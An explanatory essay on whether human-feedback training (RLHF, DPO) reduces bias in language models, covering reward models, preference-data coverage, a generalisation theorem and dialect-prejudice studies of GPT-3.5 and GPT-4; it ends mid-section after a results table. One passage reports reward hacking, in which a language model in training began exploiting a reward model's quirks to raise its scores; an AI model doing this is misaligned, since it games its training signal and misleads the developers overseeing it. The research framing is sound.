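# Human feedback training as a defence against bias in language models, and whether it reaches dialects and topics the raters never saw

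## How human feedback is used to train bias out of a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Raters compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Developers use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful and less prejudiced. If raters keep choosing answers without slurs or stereotypes, the model should learn to produce fewer of both.

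Bias here means that a model describes or treats people differently depending on the group they belong to, or seem to belong to. Raters supplied hundreds of thousands of comparisons for the first large systems, but these cover only a tiny part of what users later type. The defence therefore works only if the model extends what it learned from those comparisons to other topics, groups and ways of writing. How training works gives some reason to expect this and some reason to doubt it.

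### From base model to reward model

Human feedback training begins with a base model, a neural network that a developer has trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The model continues text fluently, but its training objective does not distinguish a fair description of a group from a contemptuous one. If a hostile sentence is a likely continuation, the model gives it a high probability.

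In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes this as the stage that makes a model follow instructions instead of just continuing the input. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step in training InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model and one of the first large systems to go through the whole procedure (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

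Writing good answers is slow and comparing them is easier, so the developer has the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and asks raters to rank them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Each pair becomes a record with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. These records are called preference data.

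The reward model learns from these records. It is usually a copy of the language model with the last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Most developers assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer *a* over answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

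Here *x* is the prompt, *r(x,a)* and *r(x,b)* are the scores of the two answers, *a ≻ b* means the rater prefers *a*, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a prompt asks why some immigrant group is lazy. An answer that rejects the premise scores 1.0, and one that accepts it scores 0.2. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Equal scores would give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

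### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

In the last step the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. No rater looks at these answers. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

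$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

*π* is the model in training, and *π(y|x)* is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. *D* is the set of training prompts, and 𝔼 is the average over those prompts and the model's answers. *π_ref* is the starting model, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and is zero if they haven't changed. The weight *β* sets how strongly training penalises this change.

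The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only near the data it learned from. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that shows this. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against only one of them. At first both reward models gave the answers rising scores. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher ones, because the language model had begun to exploit that reward model's quirks. Developers have still often set the penalty low. OpenAI used a *β* of 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Anthropic used 0.001, a penalty so small that Bai and colleagues thought it might have made no real difference.

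The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*π\** is the best possible model under the objective, exp is the exponential function, and *Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt *x* add up to one. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/*β*), which means this kind of training reweights the answers the starting model would already have given.

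Training therefore reduces a prejudice only if the reward model scores prejudiced answers lower than neutral ones. For example, the starting model might give a prejudiced answer to a prompt 30% of the time and a neutral answer 70% of the time. If the neutral answer scores 0.8 higher and *β* is 0.2, training reduces the prejudiced answer's share to below 1%. If both answers score the same, the split stays at 30 to 70, however long training continues.

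The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for all prompts, so a change learned on one kind of prompt can spread to others. This spread is called transfer, and no formula here predicts how far it goes.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the answer has become relative to the starting model, plus a term containing *Z(x)*. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a training objective that involves only the language model and the preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on this objective, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers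 that of the rejected one, with larger steps when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO keeps the penalty for drifting, which is built in through the comparison with the starting model. Because DPO learns from the same sort of preference comparisons as RLHF, it has the same problem with anything they leave out. "Preference tuning" covers both methods, and an "aligned model" is one that has been through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

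### How bias becomes a training target

Nothing in these formulas mentions prejudice. It enters through what developers ask raters to do and through the prompts that the raters see.

To reduce bias, OpenAI relied mostly on its choice of raters and the instructions it gave them. Applicants took a test on recognising sensitive speech and had to say for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise it. Raters ticked a box if an answer denigrated a protected class. The written guidance for the final evaluations defined a harmless answer partly as one not "using biased language against a particular group". But bias was a minor target in the training data. Raters labelling that data were told to put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness, and only about 7% of the prompts for the reward model touched on sensitive content.

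Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and about 44,000 from red-teaming, in which raters try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. In the red-teaming task, titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", raters picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn, and training treated the other as the better one. The researchers mostly let raters decide what counted as harmful, so the data cover the prejudices that those raters thought to provoke.

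When a prompt invites prejudice, the preferred answer is typically a refusal or a correction. Asked whether one skin colour is better, Anthropic's model replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion. Asked why liberals are so stupid, it said it did not understand the question, whereas InstructGPT listed reasons why people might see them that way. Bai and colleagues wanted more answers that explain what is wrong with a request, but their data gave little guidance on that because raters had been choosing the worse answer, which teaches a model what to avoid. A flat refusal scores well, and a model can produce one just by detecting that a request is harmful.

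Another of their published samples shows what this can miss. Asked about the best career path for a woman, the same model recommended following one's passion, then suggested jobs with flexibility for raising a family, such as nursing and teaching. The question contains no insult and asks for nothing forbidden, but the answer still contains a stereotype. This is a single sample, though Bai and colleagues did not pick it for effect, since they generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one that their reward model ranked in the middle.

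### What the first systems achieved

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on three public tests. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginning of a sentence, and an automatic classifier scores the continuation for toxicity. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs consist of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun or a name. For example, a mechanic has completed "his" or "her" repair job, or a hard worker is called Carl or Jerome. A model with no preference gives both sentences the same probability, which corresponds to an entropy of 1 bit, and a model that gives all the probability to one of them scores 0. The figures below are for the largest versions, which have 175 billion parameters.

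| Test | Instruction added to the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts (lower is less toxic) | None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| | Be respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| | Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| Winogender (higher is less biased) | None | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| | Be respectful and unbiased | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs (higher is less biased) | None | 0.410 | 0.413 |
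| | Be respectful and unbiased | 0.362 | 0.243 |

When asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the request, and InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for offensive text. These results suggest that the training improved the model's ability to follow instructions more than it reduced any tendency toward toxicity. InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in the two bias tests, and the instruction to be respectful made its scores worse. The worse scores are hard to interpret because the tests use entropy, which measures how certain a model is regardless of whether it favours the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues observed that the instructed models were more certain of their choices whether or not those choices were stereotypical.

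Anthropic trained its assistant against harmful answers, but the results on bias were still mixed. Bai and colleagues had the model complete sentences about people of various races and religions and measured the sentiment of the completions. After training, sentiment rose for every group. It was harder to tell whether the gaps between groups had narrowed, partly because the sentiment classifier was crude. For example, it gave a score near zero to a neutral sentence about an atheist sceptical of religious dogma. A second test, BBQ-Lite, found little bias even in models with no such training, so the researchers distrusted the test.

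The gender results are the most informative. Trained models had almost stopped completing sentences like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so Bai and colleagues reworded the test and found that the associations between occupations and genders closely followed those of the underlying language model. The large trained models behaved much like the original sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier. The team had also checked the reward model, using 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered terms, and had found no substantial preference for either gender. Together, these findings fit the formula above, because a reward model that scores "he" and "she" equally does not correct a starting model that favours one of them. Bai and colleagues do not draw this connection themselves, and a correlation on one test cannot establish it, but it would explain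 why training left the gender bias largely unchanged.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and two were Black. Over 96% of the training data was in English. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of raters whose data it had not seen. It was accurate 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data it had seen. This is encouraging for new raters from the same pool, but the test did not cover new dialects or topics.

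Anthropic used workers in the United States, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Of 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and one was Black. Of 115 workers in a larger group that worked less regularly, 94 were white and ten were Black. Neither company's published survey results include the dialects that raters speak.

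Developers in 2026 mix human comparisons with comparisons made by other language models, and seldom publish the proportions. The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic kept human feedback for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness using written principles. Of the four open chat models that Ryan and colleagues examined in 2024, three had been tuned on feedback from GPT-4 and one on feedback from people. The instruction about bias for an AI judge goes in a prompt. For example, a prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tells the judge to consider whether a response is "offensive or discriminatory".

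### Dialect, overt bias and covert bias

A dialect is a variety of a language that a particular region or social group uses, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. The two that matter most here are African American English (AAE), which many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, and Standard American English (SAE), the variety that schools and employers tend to treat as neutral. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, give the same question in both:

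- SAE: "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"
- AAE: "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The AAE version leaves out "is" and the possessive ending but keeps the meaning. Mire and colleagues produced it with translation rules that AAE speakers had checked, so it only approximates how an AAE speaker might write.

Overt bias is bias that a model shows when the prompt names a group, for instance when a user asks what Black people are like. Covert bias appears when the group is only implied. For example, a model might rate the writer of a job application in AAE as less intelligent than the writer of one with the same content in SAE, though neither text mentions race. Raters can easily mark down an insulting answer about a named group, but a rater who sees one lukewarm assessment of one applicant has nothing to compare it with and no reason to suspect that the same application in SAE would have done better.

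## Why feedback cannot cover every topic and every way of writing

To check a model for bias everywhere, raters would have to see every combination of social group, topic, dialect and type of task. For illustration, 40 groups, 250 topics, 30 dialects and 10 types of task (such as answering a question or assessing a job application) would make 3 million combinations. A developer with 300,000 comparisons, nearly twice as many as Anthropic collected for its first assistant, could cover at most one combination in ten.

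Each of those combinations would get a single comparison, which is weak evidence because raters often disagree. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a separate reward model to check the recorded choices in five open preference datasets. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches may be the reward model's mistakes, but a developer can't tell from a single label whether that is the case.

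### What preference datasets contain

Real comparisons are spread very unevenly across languages and topics. Most developers of leading models keep their preference data private, so the public figures describe open datasets. One of the largest, SynPref-40M, has about 40 million pairs, more than ten times the number of combinations in the illustration. Yet *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that over 95% of the pairs are in English and about 2.5% in Chinese, and that information seeking and coding make up more than 70%. It also estimates that 73.8% of the pairs are low in controversy. Collecting more pairs in this way mostly adds examples of the languages and topics that are already common.

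Djuhera and colleagues found a similar concentration in smaller datasets. They had a language model sort the prompts by task in every dataset except one that contains only code. Information seeking made up 37–51% of each dataset, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2–6% each.

Public websites attract a wider range of languages. *mR3* (2025) describes a preference dataset covering 126 languages from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. English makes up 52% of the data, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%. Polish has far fewer speakers than Chinese, so these shares must reflect who visits the site. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports a sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of public chats with various models. English made up 76.3% of the sample, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users, and Arabic,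 Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. These conversations have no preference labels, so they show what people typed, not what raters judged.

None of these figures distinguishes between kinds of English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched 21 public post-training datasets for words that differ between American and British English. The American form made up 80.47% of the matches in preference data and 86.86% in preference data about safety. British forms were a small minority, although British English is the standard in schools, newspapers and governments in many countries.

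Dialects without that backing are much rarer in preference data. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a detector for grammatical features of African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) over the preference data for two families of open models. It flagged 0.81% of prompts for OLMo 2 and 0.64% for Tülu 3. These figures are too high. In a check of eight flagged examples, at most two contained dialect, and the others included answer templates with the words "or not", which the detector had mistaken for dialect grammar.

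A pair of answers to a prompt in African American English (AAE) also gives the model no information about using AAE in its answers unless one answer uses more of it than the other. Kou and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers had the same density of AAE features in 87% of the pairs whose prompts were flagged as AAE.

### African American English in pretraining text

Preference tuning starts from a model trained on far more text than the comparisons contain, so the model may have learned a dialect in pretraining that the comparisons lack. Pretraining does little to make up for missing AAE, which accounts for only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). The figures come from *Data Caricatures*, in which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over 12 open text collections,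 using samples for the largest. AAE's share of FineWeb-Edu, which they treated as a baseline, is well below that range because its makers kept only highly educational pages.

| Text | Stage | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Pretraining | 0.0009% of documents | Deas and colleagues |
| RedPajama | Pretraining | 0.007% of documents | Deas and colleagues |
| C4 | Pretraining | 0.07% of documents | Deas and colleagues |
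| RedPajama-v2 | Pretraining | 0.18% of documents | Deas and colleagues |
| WildChat | Users' first messages to a chatbot | 0.50%, or about 0.12% after a human check | Kou and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 data | Preference tuning | 0.64% of prompts (AAE or Singlish) | Kou and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 data | Preference tuning | 0.81% of prompts (AAE or Singlish) | Kou and colleagues |

The two teams used different detectors and counted different units, so the table cannot show whether AAE is rarer in pretraining or in preference tuning. Both detectors also produced many false alarms. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE to read flagged texts from C4. The readers found AAE features in fewer than half of them, and in only 23% of those with the highest classifier confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

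Much of the AAE that looks genuine is not everyday writing either. In the filtered version of C4, about 12% of the flagged documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Of the texts in that version that contained AAE features, the readers judged 51% unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. A model trained on such material could learn how AAE sounds in a song or an advertisement but see few examples of a speaker asking for advice. Developers' automatic filters probably worsen the shortage, since 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove AAE than standard English.

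### What the labels leave undetermined

When the data do not cover something, the reward model still gives it a score. A very small reward model shows where that score comes from. Suppose the reward depends on only two things, and leave helpfulness aside:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 f_1(x,y) + w_2 f_2(x,y)$$

Here *f₁* is 1 if the answer applies a stereotype to a group that the prompt names, and 0 otherwise. *f₂* is 1 if the answer applies a stereotype to someone because of the dialect in the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* set how much each kind of stereotype raises or lowers the score, so a developer trying to prevent both kinds wants both weights to be negative.

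Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label depends only on the gap between two answers' scores:

$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = w_1\,[f_1(x,a) - f_1(x,b)] + w_2\,[f_2(x,a) - f_2(x,b)]$$

If every prompt in the data is in SAE, *f₂* is 0 for both answers, so the last bracket is always zero and *w₂* drops out. Values of −2, 0 and 2 for *w₂* fit the data equally well, and a million more such comparisons would not change this. With a prompt in AAE, *w₂* also drops out if both answers contain the stereotype or neither does.

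Training leaves *w₂* at its starting value, because each update changes a weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers, and the feature for *w₂* never differs. That starting value could be zero in this small model, but a real reward model's initial treatment of dialect comes from the language model.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) contains a general version of this result. It proves that the fitted weights approach the true ones when researchers measure the error in a semi-norm, a kind of distance that can be zero between two different points. For the two-weight reward, with *w₁\** and *w₂\** as the true weights, the squared distance is

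$$p\,(w_1 - w_1^{*})^2 + 0 \cdot (w_2 - w_2^{*})^2$$

where *p* is the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ in *f₁*. The error in *w₂* counts for nothing, so the distance can shrink to zero while *w₂* remains completely wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general work on the theory of deep learning, puts it briefly: inferring a reward from comparisons is "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

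Even when a feature varies in the data, comparisons cannot separate its effect from that of another feature perfectly correlated with it, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. In their example, if every answer about work is formal, we cannot tell from the labels whether people like formality in those answers. The same could happen with prejudice. If every stereotyped answer in the data also contains an insult, a reward model that penalises only insults fits the data as well as one that penalises stereotypes. The model that penalises only insults would then not penalise a polite stereotype, such as the advice that a woman should consider nursing.

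Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe another problem that arises when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's red-teaming workers did. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and may prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on such data can wrongly apply the preferences of the people who raise a topic to everyone who asks about it.

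Even when two responses differ in how they stereotype a dialect, comparing them may still fail to correct the bias if raters overlook the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot separate what people value from what they pay attention to and what they choose by default. If raters split evenly between two assessments of a job applicant, it could mean they found both equally fair, or that nobody noticed one was condescending. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can resolve this ambiguity, which is a particular problem for covert bias because raters easily miss it.

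### From an undetermined weight to a biased answer

The formula for the trained model gives the practical consequence. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes *Z(x)* and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model must describe a person as either "lazy" or "clever". Before feedback training, it is three times as likely to choose "lazy", both when the prompt names the person's group and when it only quotes the person speaking AAE. Raters have marked down stereotypes about named groups, so *w₁* is −2, and *β* is 0.5. When the prompt names the group, training multiplies the ratio of "lazy" to "clever" by exp(−2/0.5), or about 0.018. The ratio falls from 3 to about 0.055, and the probability of "lazy" falls from 75% to about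 5%.

When the prompt only quotes the dialect, the result depends on *w₂*. If *w₂* is zero, both words get equal reward and "lazy" stays three times as probable as "clever". If it is 0.5, which fits the same data just as well, "lazy" becomes about eight times as probable and its share rises to 89%. An evaluator who tests only prompts that name the group would miss this and conclude that the bias had almost gone. A low *β* makes the problem worse because it enlarges the effect of every difference in reward, including those that no rater intended.

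Haq and Saldías found a comparable split in two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was a Black man, but refusals fell to nearly zero when the instruction was in African American English (AAE) and did not mention race. The models' caution about a stated identity evidently did not extend to the dialect. Because the experiment used finished models, it cannot show whether a reward model caused the difference. It also measured refusals, which may disadvantage the user in one case and protect them in another.

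### A generalisation theorem and its coverage condition

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that human feedback training works on prompts outside the training set, but the guarantee depends on coverage. It assumes a linear reward, meaning that each answer has a list of numerical features, *φ(x,a)*, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, as in the two-weight example.

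The theorem's main condition is feature coverage. For any prompt and any answer, it must be possible to write the features as

$$\phi(x,a) = V_S\, b_S(x,a) + \rho_S(x,a), \qquad \|\rho_S(x,a)\| \le \varepsilon_n$$

The matrix *V_S* records how the features vary among the model's answers to the *n* training prompts. The term *V_S b_S(x,a)* is the part of a new answer that combinations of this variation can reproduce, and *ρ_S(x,a)* is the remainder. The largest possible remainder, *ε_n*, must shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*. As developers add prompts, they must therefore come closer to covering every feature that an answer could have.

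If this holds, the difference in training objective between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, apart from constants and logarithmic terms. A hundred times as many prompts would cut the bound on the error to about a tenth. The theorem's main strength is that the bound does not grow with the number of features, since language models use thousands. The bound gets weaker if some covered features vary much less than others.

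For stochastic gradient training, the kind closest to what developers use, the bound reaches the same rate only after about *n*⁴ steps. The 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would require more than 10¹⁸ steps by this bound. Training may well succeed much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Li and colleagues checked their results in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, not on a language model.

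The condition fails when the training data don't cover a feature. In the two-weight example with prompts only in SAE, *f₂* never varies, so *V_S* has no component in that direction. A stereotyped answer to a prompt in AAE has the features (0, 1), and no combination of the variation in training can produce the 1. The remainder has length 1 however large *n* is. Because the condition has to hold for every prompt and answer, the theorem then gives no guarantee, for dialect or for anything else.

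Even where the condition holds, the theorem limits only an average over all prompts, which may barely change when the model fails on a rare dialect. Suppose 0.12% of prompts are in AAE, the rate Kou and colleagues estimated for WildChat, and the model loses a full point of reward on each. The average falls by only 0.0012. With 33,000 prompts, 1/√*n* is about 0.0055, so the permitted error would be more than four times the drop caused by AAE prompts, even with all the constants set to 1.

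The theorem also does not address the problem that labels can leave the reward undetermined, because Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every answer. Their *n* therefore counts prompts, not human comparisons. If a developer uses a learned reward that gives dialect the wrong weight, good generalisation means that the model reliably applies that wrong weight to new prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a stable algorithm will pass on social biases in its training data, and that a linear reward may not capture more complicated human preferences.

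### Why a gap in the data need not become a gap in behaviour

The two-weight example partly assumes its own conclusion, because it gives each kind of stereotype a separate weight. A neural network might instead have a single internal feature for demeaning descriptions of people, which responds whether the prompt names a group or only implies one. Raters who mark down insults to named groups would then lower the reward for both kinds of stereotype.

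Even a modest overlap between how a model represents stereotypes about dialects and about named groups could greatly reduce dialect bias, at least while *β* is low. Suppose the reward depends on one shared feature, *f₁* + *c f₂*, with a weight of −2, where *c* measures how strongly a dialect stereotype activates the feature. With *c* = 0, "lazy" remains three times as probable as "clever" when the prompt quotes AAE. With *c* = 1, the ratio drops to 0.055, as it does for named groups. With *c* = 0.25, the penalty is 0.5 and the ratio falls to about 1.1, so a quarter of the full overlap removes nearly all the preference for "lazy" in this example.

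Shared features could also make the 3 million combinations easier to cover. If groups, topics, varieties and tasks each contributed separately to the reward, a reward model would need to learn only 40 + 250 + 30 + 10 = 330 numbers, and 300,000 comparisons would be plenty. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, a reward model can predict preferences between texts it has never seen if a limited set of underlying features determines the reward and the data contain those features in all their combinations. They doubt that the effects simply add up, however. For instance, the ideal length of an answer depends on whether the task is a summary or a story. Covert bias also involves an interaction between features, since the same lukewarm assessment may be fair to one applicant and prejudiced when the model gives it only to people who write in AAE.

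There is some direct evidence on whether models represent dialects in a shared way, but it is mixed. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared matched texts using a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Pairs of SAE and rule-generated dialect texts had a similarity above 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. Tweets in AAE and their human rewrites in SAE scored 0.92, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. If reward models represent meaning in a similar way, what they learn from SAE has a good chance of applying to AAE.

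Yang also found that a simple classifier reading the internal state of nine models at the point of answering could tell AAE prompts from SAE ones with at least 99% accuracy. A reward model could therefore treat the two dialects differently, though the test does not show that any model does. Another result is more worrying for transfer. Yang calculated how base models would change their parameters after reading each text, and the changes for an AAE text and its SAE equivalent were less alike than those for two unrelated SAE texts. These calculations were for next-word prediction, and updates from preference data may behave differently.

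Researchers have to estimate transfer by training a model on some inputs and testing it on others, because neither the number of missing combinations nor the coverage theorem gives the value of *c* for a real network.

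## A before-and-after test of dialect prejudice in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

OpenAI trained GPT-3 without human feedback and its successor GPT-3.5 with it, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether the training's effect on bias extends to dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues made this comparison in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). GPT-3.5 associated Black people with much more favourable words than GPT-3 did when the prompt named their race. When the prompt only quoted someone writing in African American English, both models' associations were about equally negative.

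Haq and Saldías think this suggests that alignment may suppress explicit cues about a group while leaving dialect cues intact. In a commentary in the same journal, *AI responds with racism to African American English*, Blodgett and Talat (2024) wrote that current feedback methods seem ineffective against covert stereotypes, but that other ways of involving people might work better. The comparison's support for these readings depends on what the researchers measured and how else the two models differ.

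### How matched guise probing works

The method adapts a sociolinguistics experiment called matched guise, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Listeners identify AAE speakers as Black more often than chance would predict, and they attach racial stereotypes to them even without knowing their race. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the recordings with tweets and the listeners with a language model.

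The test needs the same content in two dialects, so Hofmann and colleagues used an existing set of 2,019 AAE tweets, each with a translation into SAE. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" in place of "I be". *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same pairs, reports that the set's makers chose tweets they could attribute to AAE with 99.9% confidence and that Mechanical Turk workers wrote the translations.

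Some translations change more than the dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Nature* study, includes a pair in which "I'm finna go to sleep" becomes "I am finally going to sleep", although "finna" means "about to". In another pair, the translator wrote "guy" in place of a form of a racial slur that the writer had used as an ordinary word for a man.

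The researchers also drew a random sample of 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets that were not translations of each other. These tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, so the comparison is less controlled but closer to real use. For example, if an employer's software screens two applicants' social media posts, the posts won't have matching content.

The researchers then put each tweet into nine prompts, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies published in 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. A further study repeated the exercise in 2012. For the paired tweets, the score of an adjective is

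$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log A_i(w) - \log S_i(w)\big]$$

Here *w* is the adjective and *n* is the number of pairs. For a given prompt, *A_i(w)* and *S_i(w)* are the probabilities of the adjective after the AAE and SAE versions of tweet *i*. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after an AAE tweet and 1% after its SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with AAE. For the unpaired tweets, the researchers first averaged the probabilities within each dialect, then took the logarithm of the ratio.

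Hofmann and colleagues summarised the scores in two ways. Stereotype strength is the average score of the adjectives that people applied to African Americans in 1933, minus the average score of all the others. Zero means that AAE raises stereotypical words no more than other words. Favourability is the average rating that people in the 2012 study gave the five highest-scoring adjectives, with more weight on the adjectives that scored higher. The ratings run from −2 to 2, with "cruel" at −1.81 and "brilliant" at 1.86.

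To test for overt bias, the researchers named a race instead of quoting a tweet, as in "A person who is black tends to be", and compared the result with the same prompt about a white person. Naming a dialect may work differently from naming a race, since Kondapally and colleagues found that it increased the bias.

### What the models associated with AAE

The main experiments covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, RoBERTa from Facebook and T5 from Google. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through human feedback training. The words GPT-4 associated most with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The words it associated most with writers of African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

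Hofmann and colleagues report that the models' covert stereotypes were closer to those of 1933 than to those of any later study, and more negative than any ever recorded in people. The claim about negativity rests on an uneven comparison. People in the Princeton studies chose the words that best described a group, whereas the models' lists contain the words whose probability rose most when SAE became AAE. "Lazy" can top such a list even if the model gives it a low probability as a description of either writer.

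The scores are also weak evidence of what a chatbot would write. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* quotes Jurafsky, one of the four researchers, as saying that the models "generate text with terrible stereotypes". But the experiment measured the probabilities of single words from a fixed list, and for GPT-4 the researchers had to restrict the model's output to that list.

### Decisions about jobs and trials

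To see whether these associations affect decisions, the researchers set up imaginary trials. Each prompt described someone accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as that person's statement, and ended with "He should be". They then checked whether "convicted" or "acquitted" was more likely to come next, after correcting for how likely each word was without the tweet. They used other prompts to test whether the models would sentence a murderer to life or death, and whether they would judge a writer's IQ to be high or low. The table gives the percentage of harsher judgements for AAE and SAE.

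| Judgement | All models tested, AAE / SAE | GPT-3.5, AAE / SAE | GPT-4, AAE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 68.7% / 62.1% | 52.5% / 34.5% | 49.8% / 35.3% |
| Sentenced to death | 27.7% / 22.8% | 41.0% / 30.2% | 10.5% / 6.2% |
| Low IQ | 67.0% / 60.3% | 36.7% / 16.1% | 94.5% / 83.0% |

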